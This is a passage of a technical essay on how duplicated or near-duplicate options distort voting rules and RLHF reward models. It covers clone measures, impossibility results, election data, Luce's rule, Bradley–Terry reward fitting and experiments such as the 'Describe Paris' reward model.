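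The problem is probably worse for long texts, because one word is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Fulbright grants that is more than 40 words long. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gives 0.98.

A large enough K will satisfy the Lipschitz condition for any negated pair unless the two embeddings are identical, but the condition then constrains the rater's values very little. One of Cao's models gave the polar bear sentence a similarity of 0.95 with its negation and 0.86 with the paraphrase. For embeddings scaled to length 1, those are distances of about 0.32 and 0.53. If a rater's values for the sentence and its negation differ by 3, which means choosing the better one about 95% of the time, K must be at least about 9.5. The condition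 then allows the values for the sentence and its paraphrase to differ by as much as 5.

Better embeddings can reduce this problem. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) retrained a model on sentences paired with negated and hedged versions. Before retraining, "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". Afterwards the figures were 0.39 and 0.85. The model's average score on general language tasks fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1.

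Better embeddings wouldn't resolve the opposite case, in which every rater values two unrelated texts alike. Suppose the prompt is "Tell me something surprising", and every rater likes a fact about octopuses exactly as much as a fact about Roman concrete. The two facts will be neighbours in nearly everyone's ranking, but a good embedding will place them far apart. The Lipschitz condition doesn't address this case, since it limits how much similar texts can differ in value but allows dissimilar texts to have the same value.

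Whether the two facts should count as duplicates depends on the purpose. Rankings are the better guide to whether an extra option will distort a count. If everyone ranks the fact about concrete just below the one about octopuses, it raises the octopus fact's Borda score exactly as a reworded copy would. Content is the better guide to whether the option adds any information, since a developer who merged the two facts would no longer know that raters enjoy hearing about concrete.

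### Deletion clones and swap clones

Where full rankings exist, there are several ways to measure how nearly voters treat two candidates as clones. Théo Delemazure defines two of them in *Independence of Approximate Clones*. Write σᵢ(x) for the position of x on voter i's ballot and n for the number of voters. Then

$$\alpha(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : |\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_i(y)| > 1 \,\}\bigr|$$

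$$\beta(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bigl(|\sigma_i(x)-\sigma_i(y)|-1\bigr)$$

The deletion measure α is the share of ballots on which x and y aren't adjacent, which are the ballots we would have to delete to make them perfect clones. The swap measure β is the average number of candidates ranked between x and y, which equals the average number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed per ballot to bring them together. Both measures are zero for perfect clones.

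In an example with ten voters and 100 candidates, the measures disagree about which pair is closer:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | a2, a1, a3, then the rest in order up to a100 |
| 4 | a1, a2, a3, then the rest in order up to a100 |
| 1 | a1, a3, a100, then the others, with a2 last |

Only the tenth voter separates a1 from a2, so α is 0.1, but that voter puts 98 candidates between them, so β is 9.8. Four voters separate a1 from a3, each with a single candidate, so α and β are both 0.4. a1 is therefore closer to a2 by deletion but much closer to a3 by swaps. Deletion seems preferable if the tenth voter is a crank or filled in the ballot backwards. If the tenth voter has a serious objection to a2, the swap measure at least reflects its strength.

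α and β are hard to interpret without knowing the number of candidates, m. Each ballot has m − 1 neighbouring pairs out of m(m − 1)/2, so the average of α over all pairs is always (m − 2)/m, however the voters rank the candidates. The average of β is always (m − 2)/3. In a four-candidate election, some pair must therefore be neighbours on at least half of the ballots.

In *Discovering Consistent Subelections*, Janeczko, Lang and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of options that only some voters treat as clones. In a survey where 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, 38.5% put the egg and the cucumber roll, the only vegetarian options, next to each other, compared with an average of 20% for all pairs. In a 2017 experiment on the French presidential election, 46.7% of participants ranked the far-left candidates Nathalie Arthaud and Philippe Poutou side by side. Another 26.6% figure came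 from participants who treated Jean-Luc Mélenchon, Benoît Hamon and Emmanuel Macron as a clone set, although the three ranged from the left to the centre-right. The researchers suggest that all three were well known and that voters saw a clear line between them and the right.

A computer can find such groups quickly because each must appear as an unbroken run on somebody's ballot, and a ballot with ten candidates has only eight runs of three. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) proves that if voters may rank a few outsiders among the members, deciding whether a group of a given size exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The paper also gives a method that is fast when the permitted number of outsiders is small. Pairs are still easy to search, since 14 candidates form only 91 of them.

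On approval ballots, where voters tick every candidate they find acceptable, perfect clones are candidates with exactly the same supporters. In *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting*, Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) measure how close two candidates are to being clones by counting the voters who tick only one of them. They warn that two unpopular candidates can look like near-clones on this measure even if no voter supports both. The same calculation can find blocs of voters with similar ballots if we swap the roles of voters and candidates.

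### Why full protection is impossible

The natural next step is to extend Tideman's axiom to every pair whose α is below some small threshold, so that either member would inherit the other's victory. Delemazure proves that no rule can do this for any threshold above zero if it follows the majority when only two candidates remain. The proof uses 2k + 1 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| k | a, b, c |
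| k | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

Everyone ranks b and c side by side, so they are perfect clones. Only the last voter separates a from b, which makes α equal to 1/(2k + 1), and we can make that as small as we like by increasing k. The rule has to elect somebody:

- If a wins, remove a. Its near-clone b should now win, but c beats b by k + 1 votes to k.
- If b wins, remove b. Its clone c should now win, but a beats c by k + 1 to k.
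- If c wins, remove c. Its clone b should now win, but a beats b by k + 1 to k.

With three candidates, β equals α, so the proof covers both measures. Ordinary independence of clones already excludes b and c as winners, so near-clones matter only if a wins. Electing a is reasonable because a beats both b and c head to head. But the extended axiom then requires b to win once a is removed, even though a majority prefers c to b, which is hard to defend. The problem seems to lie more with the axiom than with the rules.

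### A weaker requirement

Delemazure therefore tries a weaker axiom, which requires only that at least one of the two near-clones can withdraw without changing whether the pair wins or whether any outsider wins. The three-candidate example satisfies it if a wins, because a still wins without b. The axiom rules out cases in which two similar candidates both lose although either would have won without the other. It still allows one to spoil the other's chances, provided that the other couldn't do the same in return.

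With four or more candidates, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method all fail even this test, however small the threshold. Here is the example for instant runoff, with 405 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 100 | a, b, c, d |
| 100 | b, a, c, d |
| 100 | d, a, b, c |
| 101 | c, d, a, b |
| 2 | a, d, b, c |
| 2 | b, d, a, c |

Only the last four voters rank another candidate between a and b. The first count gives a and b 102 votes each, c 101 and d 100. Instant runoff eliminates d, then c, and a beats b by 303 to 102. If b withdraws, 100 of its votes go to a and two go to d, which puts d ahead of c by 102 to 101. Instant runoff then eliminates c, whose 101 votes go to d, and d beats a by 203 to 202. If a withdraws instead, d beats b by the same margin, so removing either near-clone changes the winner from a to d.

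The example for Ranked Pairs and Schulze can have 2,026 voters, of whom 13 rank another candidate between a and b. Candidate a beats b by a margin of 2,006, b beats c by 12, c beats a by 8, a beats d by 4, d beats b by 2, and c ties with d. Both rules elect a, because the path from a through b to c is stronger than c's direct victory over a. Without b, that path disappears and c wins. Without a, d wins because it beats b, which beats c. Perfect clones would have identical results against c, but here b beats c while a loses to it, because ten voters rank b above c and c above a.

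With three candidates, instant runoff satisfies the weaker axiom as long as α is at most one third and the count produces a single winner. If the count eliminates one of the near-clones first, that candidate could have stayed out without changing the winner. If it eliminates the outsider first, at most a third of voters rank the outsider top. At most another third rank it between the near-clones, because α limits the share of voters who separate the pair. The remaining voters, at least a third, prefer both near-clones to the outsider. At least half of the voters who rank the outsider in the middle also prefer the same one of the near-clones to it. In total, at least half of all voters prefer that near-clone to the outsider, so the other can withdraw safely.

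Ranked Pairs and Schulze, which are equivalent with three candidates, satisfy the weaker axiom for every value of α when there is a single winner, so the pair a and b needn't be similar at all. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If the rule elects c, b can withdraw and c still wins, because c beats a. If the rule elects a or b, a can withdraw and the pair still wins, because b beats c.

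The argument extends to larger elections with a small Smith set, which is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group head to head. A Condorcet winner is a Smith set of one. If there are no head-to-head ties and the Smith set has at most three members, any rule that always elects one of them and isn't affected by candidates outside the set satisfies the weaker axiom. Ranked Pairs and Schulze qualify, but instant runoff doesn't, because it can eliminate a Condorcet winner. Delemazure cites earlier studies which found that most large elections have a Condorcet winner and that the rest usually have a Smith set of at most three. In the 2,026-voter example, the Smith set contains all four candidates.

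### How close the count has to be

All of these counterexamples involve very close counts, for a general reason. If a rule is independent of perfect clones and a share α of the ballots separates x from y, we can move x next to y on those ballots and leave the other candidates in order. The two are now perfect clones, so removing x can't affect any outsider's result or whether the pair wins. Removing x from the altered ballots leaves the same ballots as removing it from the originals, so removing x from the originals can cause a failure only if moving x on that share of the ballots would itself have changed the result.

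If 1% of voters rank another candidate between two near-duplicates, a clone-proof rule will still handle the pair correctly in any election whose result would stay the same if 1% of the ballots changed. This guarantee is much less useful when a quarter of voters rank someone between them, as often happens in practice.

### What happens with real ballots

Delemazure analysed 1,070 ballot collections from local elections in Scotland, where each ward elects several councillors and a party often nominates more than one candidate. None contained a pair of perfect clones. For the closest pair in each election, α averaged 0.24 and β averaged 0.44. Of the pairs with α of 0.2 or less, 99.4% were from the same party. The closest pair from different parties had an average α of 0.45.

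These figures include only voters who ranked every candidate. Scottish voters don't have to rank everyone, and those who rank only their own party's candidates may be the most likely to keep them together. If so, the figures understate how close candidates from the same party are to being clones.

Perfect clones are common in small groups. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator trained to write statements that people with different political opinions could all accept. The study had 5,734 participants and produced 2,581 sets of ballots in which five people ranked four statements. Delemazure found perfect clones, meaning two statements ranked next to each other on all five ballots, in 36.5% of these sets. Random rankings would have produced them in 17.3%, because each of the six pairs has a one in 32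 chance of being neighbours on every ballot.

The excess could mean that the mediator wrote similar statements or that the participants agreed. If five people submit the same ranking, any two neighbouring statements in it are perfect clones, however different their texts. Of 48 figure skating competitions with seven to nine judges each, 46% had perfect clones, mostly because the judges ranked the skaters in much the same order.

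The next table shows how often each rule satisfied the axioms in these data. The paper's caption gives the figures as the share of cases that violate the axioms, but that must be a slip, because instant runoff and Ranked Pairs score 100% for perfect clones. Near-clones are pairs of candidates that at least one voter separates but no more than 20% do. Figures in brackets are for the weaker axiom. The last column gives the share of elections in which any losing candidate could have withdrawn without changing the result.

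| Data | Rule | Perfect clones | Near-clones | All pairs | Any loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Instant runoff | 100% | 85% (96%) | 62% (96%) | 90% |
| Deliberation | Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% (96%) | 62% (97%) | 95% |
| Deliberation | Borda | 91% | 71% (93%) | 54% (92%) | 78% |
| Deliberation | Plurality | 91% | 73% (92%) | 48% (90%) | 74% |
| Skating | Instant runoff | 100% | 100% (100%) | 92% (100%) | 100% |
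| Skating | Ranked Pairs | 100% | 100% (100%) | 92% (100%) | 100% |
| Skating | Borda | 100% | 100% (100%) | 91% (99%) | 96% |
| Skating | Plurality | 100% | 100% (100%) | 91% (99%) | 96% |
| Scotland | Instant runoff | – | 94% (100%) | 76% (99%) | 93% |
| Scotland | Ranked Pairs | – | 94% (100%) | 78% (99%) | 98% |
| Scotland | Borda | – | 84% (92%) | 72% (98%) | 84% |
| Scotland | Plurality | – | 84% (87%) | 66% (96%) | 68% |

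The rules performed almost equally well on the skating data, because most competitions had a clear winner. In the other two datasets, instant runoff and Ranked Pairs did better than Borda and plurality throughout. They failed more often in the deliberations than in Scotland, which is unsurprising because a single ballot can easily change the result when there are five voters.

Every rule satisfied the strong axiom more often for near-clones than for pairs in general, and plurality improved about as much as instant runoff. Part of the improvement therefore does not come from clone-proofness. If the winner withdraws, a very similar candidate is likely to win under almost any rule.

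Delemazure concludes that the weaker axiom may be too weak to be of much use, since all four rules satisfied it for at least 90% of pairs. In the deliberations, instant runoff violated it less often for pairs that every voter separated than for pairs that only 40% separated. Pairs that far apart usually included an obvious loser, which could be removed without changing the winner.

But the Scottish figures suggest that the weaker axiom does detect vote splitting and teaming. Plurality satisfied it for 96% of all pairs but only 87% of near-clone pairs, and Borda's rate fell from 98% to 92%. Both problems should be worst among near-clones, yet instant runoff and Ranked Pairs had almost no failures there. For ordinary elections, these results seem a better guide to choosing a rule than the impossibility theorem, which needs only one awkward set of ballots. They are weaker evidence about settings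 where someone can add unlimited near-copies, because the Scottish parties could not.

Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule can satisfy even the weaker axiom with four or more candidates. Choosing the winner by lottery might help, because probabilities can change by small amounts and a single winner can't. The axiom would then require only that removing a near-clone change each candidate's chances by a small amount that depends on α or β.

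## How duplicated responses change a learned reward

Near-copies of a response can affect a chatbot's training in two ways. Some choice models assign every option on a list its own share of probability, so adding a copy reduces the shares of unrelated options. Copies in the training data can also change a reward model's scores, even for responses that nobody copied. The two effects are easy to confuse because both come from the Bradley–Terry formula and related formulas, but a remedy for one may not fix the other.

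### The red bus and the blue bus

The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Under Luce's rule, the probability of choosing x from a list S is

$$P(x \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{\sum_{y \in S} e^{r(y)}}$$

The ratio of two options' probabilities is then the same on every list that contains both. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It concerns the probabilities of individual choices, whereas Arrow's condition of the same name concerns a group's ranking.

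Suppose a commuter drives to work half the time and takes a red bus the other half, so the two options have equal scores. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. Luce's rule now gives the car, the red bus and the blue bus a probability of 1/3 each. A sensible forecast would leave the car at 1/2 and give each bus 1/4.

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using records instead of buses. In his example, a person chooses a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony with probability 3/5, and with the same probability over another recording of that symphony. When all three records are on offer, Luce's rule puts the probability of choosing Debussy at only 3/7, so adding the second Beethoven recording makes the person more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy. Daniel McFadden, who used Luce's rule to forecast travel, helped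 make the bus version famous.

In the 1970s McFadden and others developed the nested logit model, which puts similar options into a group and lets the group compete as a unit. With the buses in a group B, the car's probability becomes

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{e^{r(\text{car})}}{e^{r(\text{car})} + \left(\sum_{j \in B} e^{r(j)/\mu}\right)^{\mu}}$$

where μ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how different the members of the group are. If all the scores are equal, two buses leave the car with a probability of 1/(1 + 2^μ). That is 1/3 when μ is 1, which is Luce's rule again, about 41% when μ is 0.5, and close to 1/2 when μ is close to 0. The analyst has to decide in advance which options belong together, which is easy with buses and much harder with paragraphs of text.

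### Probability that adds up over wordings

Luce's rule reappears in the last step of RLHF, because developers penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting point as it learns to score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the ideal result of this training. In a common notation, the trained model writes response y with probability

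$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. If several wordings of one answer have the same reward, their probabilities add up to an amount proportional to e^{r/β} times the sum of their starting probabilities. A model that started with equal probabilities for all texts would therefore give an answer with ten wordings ten times the probability of an equally good answer with one.

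Real starting models don't give all texts equal probability, which makes the effect milder. Suppose the starting model gives one answer in three wordings, each with probability 20%, and a different answer in a single wording with probability 40%. If all four texts have the same reward, the trained model still gives the first answer 60% of the time. Adding a fourth wording doesn't change that share if its probability comes entirely from the other three. The share depends on how often the starting model gives the answer in any wording, which reflects its earlier training more than anything the raters said.

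This effect also shrinks as the penalty gets weaker. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by about 22,000, far more than any plausible difference in the number of wordings. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a weak penalty also magnifies mistakes in the reward.

Some training methods are much more sensitive to the number of wordings. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, analyse inclusive learning, which fits the language model's own probabilities to the raters' choices without a separate reward model. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has ten equally likely wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has N. To match the choices, each wording of the popular idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. The popular idea's total probability is then 15/(15 + N), which is 60% when N is 10, as the designers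 intended, but only 13% when N is 100. Since long texts can vary in more ways than short ones, the researchers expect such methods to favour ideas that take many words to express.

### Choosing from more than two responses

Developers can also run into the bus problem when they fit a reward model to raters' choices among three or more responses. Xu and colleagues imagine a list with two equivalent responses that 60% of raters like and a third that the other 40% like. The majority splits evenly, so the responses receive 30%, 30% and 40% of the choices. A reward model that follows Luce's rule then scores the third response highest, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If raters had seen only one response of each kind, the popular one would have led by about 0.41.

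The error gets worse as the starting model gets better at writing what most people like, because more lists then contain several competing popular responses. Xu and colleagues derive a general condition for the failure. For lists of three, the reward model scores the unpopular kind higher whenever the majority is smaller than (1 + ζ)/3, where ζ is the probability that the starting model writes the popular kind. With ζ at 90%, the unpopular kind scores higher even when 63% of people prefer the popular kind.

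One test of this used the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the raters and chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on 800 pairs agreed with about 70% of the choices in a separate test. Another, trained on 800 lists of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, did worse than chance. Luce's rule explains why. The three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each gets about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

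Pairwise comparisons avoid this failure, as does the common practice of converting a longer ranking into pairs. When a rater compares the car with the red bus, the blue bus can't take votes from either. But the reward model has to fit many comparisons at once, and copies can still distort that fit.

### Why rewards follow average win rates

Let p(x ≻ y) be the share of comparisons between x and y that x wins, m the number of responses, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}), so that the Bradley–Terry model predicts that x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). The standard method, regularised maximum likelihood, chooses the rewards that minimise

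$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x \neq y} p(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$$

where the first sum counts each pair in both orders. The last term is a small penalty that stops rewards from growing without limit when a response wins every comparison. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward must be zero. For response x this gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y \neq x}\Bigl[\sigma\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr) - p(x \succ y)\Bigr] + \lambda\, r(x) = 0$$

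Each bracket is the model's predicted win rate for x against one opponent minus the actual rate. If we count every response as drawing with itself, which adds the same constant to both sides, we can rearrange the equation as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} p(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y}\sigma\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr) + \lambda\, r(x)$$

The left-hand side is the average win rate of x. If we replace r(x) on the right-hand side with a variable t and hold the fitted rewards r(y) fixed, we get the same strictly increasing function of t for every response x. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate, and average win rates rank responses in the same order as the Borda count.

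Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for data in which raters differ in ways that are missing from the reward model's input. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, and list several people who later rediscovered it.

Copies matter because, apart from the penalty, the equation only requires the reward model to match each response's average result. The model can get individual match-ups badly wrong as long as the errors cancel out. A copy of y adds another opponent like y to each response's average, which raises the average for responses that do well against y and lowers it for those that do badly.

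In practice, the average depends on how often each kind of opponent appears in the data, so removing duplicates from the list of responses isn't enough. If a developer gives two copies of a response the same label but keeps all the comparisons, the training loss is the same as if the copies had separate labels and equal rewards. To reduce the duplicates' influence, the developer has to discard some of the comparisons or give them less weight.

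### How a copy of the last response changes the first

Procaccia and colleagues use a small population to prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to clones. It has three groups of raters, who value responses a, b and c as follows:

| Group | r(a) | r(b) | r(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | ln 100 | ln 10 | 0 |
| 30% | ln 10 | 0 | ln 100 |
| 30% | 0 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

Within each group, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each choice. For a against b, the first group chooses a with probability 100/110 and the second with probability 10/11, both about 0.91. The third group chooses a with probability 1/101, or about 0.01. The average over the population is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.64. The same calculation for the other pairs gives the remaining win rates:

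| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Against copy of c | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 0.45 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.91 |

With three responses, a has the highest total and therefore the highest reward. Then someone adds an exact copy of c, which also scores 1.91. Response b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c 45% of the time, so the copy adds 0.19 more to b's total than to a's. This exceeds a's lead of 0.09, so b now ranks first.

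The rewards are closer together than the totals, which are sums of win rates. If the penalty λ is negligible, solving the equations gives rewards of about 0.12 for a, 0 for b and −0.12 for c. After the copying, they are about 0.04, 0.14 and −0.09. The reward model now predicts that a typical rater will slightly prefer b to a, although raters choose a in 64% of comparisons between the two. The final training step can amplify these small gaps. If the starting model writes a and b equally often and β is 0.05, the model trained without the copies writes a about 11 times as often as b, while the model trained with them writes b about 7 times as often as a.

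This is a case of crowding, since c comes last both times. Someone who wanted b to win could help it by submitting versions of c, the response that b beats most easily. Submitting more versions of b would not help, because it would raise a's total by more than b's. A developer who looked only for suspicious copies of the winning response would miss the added versions of c.

The majority preferences form a cycle, since a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, but there is still a case for a. It has the highest average of the scores the raters themselves would assign, at 2.53 compared with 2.30 for b and 2.07 for c, and copying c doesn't change these averages. Ranked Pairs also chooses a with or without the copy, because it discards c's victory over a, the narrowest of the three.

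Estimating the raters' average reward directly would avoid the effect of copies, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. Procaccia and colleagues prove it with pairs of populations that produce identical comparison data. For instance, everyone in one population might value b above a by 0.69. In another, half the raters might value b above a by 4.61, while the other half value a above b by 0.65. In both populations a wins a third of its comparisons with b, but the average advantage of b is 0.69 in the first and 1.98 in the second.

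### When copies do no harm

If all raters share one reward function r* and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, copies stop affecting the learned reward once there are enough data. The actual win rate of x against y is then σ(r*(x) − r*(y)) for every pair. Setting r equal to r* makes every bracket in the derivative zero, so their average is zero no matter how often each opponent appears. With a very small penalty, the fitted rewards are therefore almost exactly r*, up to a constant, with or without copies.

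The three-group population has no such solution. Under a single reward function, its choices between a and b and between b and c would imply that a beats c about 76% of the time, but a wins 45%. Any set of scores therefore gets at least one of the three rates wrong, and duplicating a response changes which errors count most in the fit.

Disagreement among raters is the obvious source of such errors, but a single rater can also cause them if the model of choice is wrong, for instance because the rater's preferences are cyclic. In small datasets, however, a change in the rewards may be justified, because extra comparisons with a copy provide some real information about a response whose record is still noisy.

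### Robustness to approximate clones

For this reason Procaccia and colleagues demand stability only when the recorded win rates equal the true ones. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for every set M of responses and every δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 with the following property. If a new response x′ lies within ε of some x in M, and r and r′ are the rewards before and after its addition, then

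$$|r'(x) - r'(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r(z) - r'(z)| \le \delta \;\text{ for every } z \in M$$

When a near-copy of a response is added to the set, the two must get almost the same reward, and the rewards of all the responses already in the set must barely change. How close the copy has to be may depend on those existing responses.

This definition is stricter than Tideman's axiom in one respect, because it protects every reward and not just the winner. Developers need this because the final training step uses the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. The definition also avoids Delemazure's impossibility result for near-clones, because rewards, unlike a single winner, can change gradually.

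Standard reward learning doesn't meet the definition, since adding a copy of c changed the rewards even though the copy's distance from c was zero. A developer can easily handle exact copies by pooling their results so that each distinct text counts once. But Procaccia and colleagues note that such preprocessing can't achieve robustness to approximate clones. If a program merges all texts within a certain distance of each other, the rewards jump when the distance between two texts crosses that threshold, much like the "ragged edges" that Tideman objected to in elections.

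### Describing Paris

To test whether clones could affect a neural network trained on text, Procaccia and colleagues built a reward model for answers to the request "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini to write descriptions focused on romance, art or food, and to simulate three types of rater. The first type, 40% of the population, really liked romance, was mildly interested in art and very uninterested in food. Another 30% ranked food first, then romance, then art, and the remaining 30% ranked art first, then food, then romance. These are the same preferences as in the three-group example, with romance as a, art as b and food as c.

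The researchers produced two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, a program drew the topics of each pair at random from romance, art and food. For the second, they added restaurants to the list of topics, so about half of the descriptions were about eating. The raters' instructions stayed the same. The researchers then trained small networks on the embeddings of the descriptions and averaged the results of 20 training runs.

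With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second, as the win-rate calculation predicts. The researchers also trained networks with a weighted method that gives similar responses less influence, and these gave each topic about the same average reward on both datasets. Rewards remained similar across the datasets when the researchers changed the range of possible responses used to calculate the weights, and with that change romance came first in both.

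The experiment shows that the effect can occur in a neural network as well as in a formula, even when no response appears in more than one comparison. But it used one prompt and no human raters, and the researchers chose preferences that they already knew to be vulnerable. They also created a large imbalance by adding restaurants, which raised the share of food descriptions from a third to a half. The win rates in the three-group example imply that b overtakes a once c supplies more than about 42% of the opponents, so a few stray copies in a large dataset would not have changed the order.

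Procaccia and colleagues say that the experiment is not evidence of how common clones are, and that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might be more balanced. Halpern and colleagues give a reason to expect many near-copies. Language models tend to concentrate on a few answers and styles, so a sample of responses often contains the same answer with the explanations in a different order or at a different length. Unequal numbers of copies are therefore likely, but we can't infer from this how often they coincide with the kind of disagreement that makes them harmful.

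*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the effect in the trained policy, again with artificial data. The preferences have the same structure as in the example of the five friends and the two-floor restaurant. When the options were red and blue, RLHF produced a policy that almost always chose blue, the majority's favourite. When the researchers added green, which every voter ranks next to red, the policy almost always chose red. A method that replaces the reward with an equilibrium still chose blue.

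### Do other training losses help?

The problem comes from Borda-like averaging, so training the reward model to imitate a better voting rule might avoid it. Two recent proposals do this to satisfy other axioms, and the three-group population is a convenient way to test how clones affect their learned rewards.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice when it can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. They attribute this to developers usually collecting only one judgement per comparison. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, and they prove that a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward.

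Copies can still change the result when each comparison has only one judgement, as the extra food descriptions did in the Paris datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to those datasets because it assumes a judgement for every pair of responses and a separate score for each response. A neural network has to give similar texts similar scores, so it effectively averages the single judgements about them and behaves like Borda again.

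When a dataset has several judgements per pair of responses, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing each pair's judgements with the majority verdict before fitting the rewards. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent AI developers already do this, treating the minority's judgements as noise. Rewards fitted to majority verdicts rank responses by how many others they beat, which is Copeland's rule. A Condorcet winner, which beats every other response, therefore always comes first, and adding copies of its rivals doesn't change this because it beats the copies too.

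The new loss fixes the problem it was designed for, but it is still vulnerable to duplicated responses when there is no Condorcet winner. In the three-group population, a, b and c each beat one other response, so all three tie. Adding a copy of c gives b a second victory, so b wins outright.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two smooth losses, one modelled on Copeland's rule and the other on the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Smoothness matters because programmers train neural networks by making many small adjustments, and a rule that only counts victories doesn't show which adjustment would help. The paper compares how losses treat majorities, unanimous preferences, Condorcet winners and irrelevant alternatives, but it doesn't cover clones.

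With one copy of c added, the Kemeny rule still ranks a first, then b, then the two versions of c. With two copies added, ranking a above all three versions of c contradicts so many comparisons that the rule instead puts b first and a last. The loss modelled on Copeland's rule probably has the same weakness, because in the limit of no smoothing, and ignoring the penalty on large gaps, it minimises the number of contradicted comparisons, as the Kemeny rule does.

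### Near-copies that everyone can tell apart

So far every response could have its own reward, except in the experiments with neural networks. Real reward models calculate rewards from a text's features, so they can also rank two near-copies in the wrong order, even if all raters agree about which is better.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain how this happens in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, building on an example from Ge and colleagues (2024). Two voters, whose votes have different weights, judge responses by their positions on a plane. The first values a response at (u, v) by u + v, and the second by −u, so they rank every pair of the responses (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) in opposite orders. The reward must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of u and v. For suitable voter weights, the best fit depends only on u and increases with it.

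Adding a near-copy of each response repeats all the old comparisons equally often, so the best fit hardly changes. If the copy of (0, 0) is at (−0.01, 0.02), both voters value it at 0.01 and the original at 0, so both prefer the copy. But the reward model scores the copy lower, because its u is lower. Correcting this would require tilting the whole reward function, which would fit the other comparisons worse. The comparison between near-copies has almost no influence on the fit, because their rewards are nearly equal whichever way the function tilts.

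The mistake would usually matter little, since the voters' values for the two responses differ by only 0.01. But it could matter a lot if the embedding put a medical answer next to its negation, as text embeddings sometimes do.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the same failure can occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and with simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two if their parameters are suitably bounded. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often large reward models fail this way.

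Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and search for the smallest corrections that make the rewards respect unanimous and majority preferences. The corrections don't carry over to new responses, so a second version of the method is also designed to reduce the errors of the linear part alone. On a set of human rankings of machine-written statements, the linear part of this version violated about 16% fewer of these preferences than a standard linear Bradley–Terry model.

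The method requires a fixed minimum gap between two responses' rewards whenever everyone prefers one response to the other. This conflicts with robustness to approximate clones, which requires the gap to shrink towards zero as the responses become more similar. Developers who want both properties would have to let the minimum gap depend on how similar the responses are.

Changing the data may be a better approach. Each comparison can be represented as a line from one response to the other in the embedding space. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if these lines are equally long and point evenly in all directions. The reward can still contradict majority preferences. Responses sampled from a language model will rarely meet these conditions, because near-copies produce some very short lines and many others that point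 in almost the same direction. A developer would have to select comparisons more evenly or give less weight to those in crowded directions.

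## Weighting options by how distinct they are

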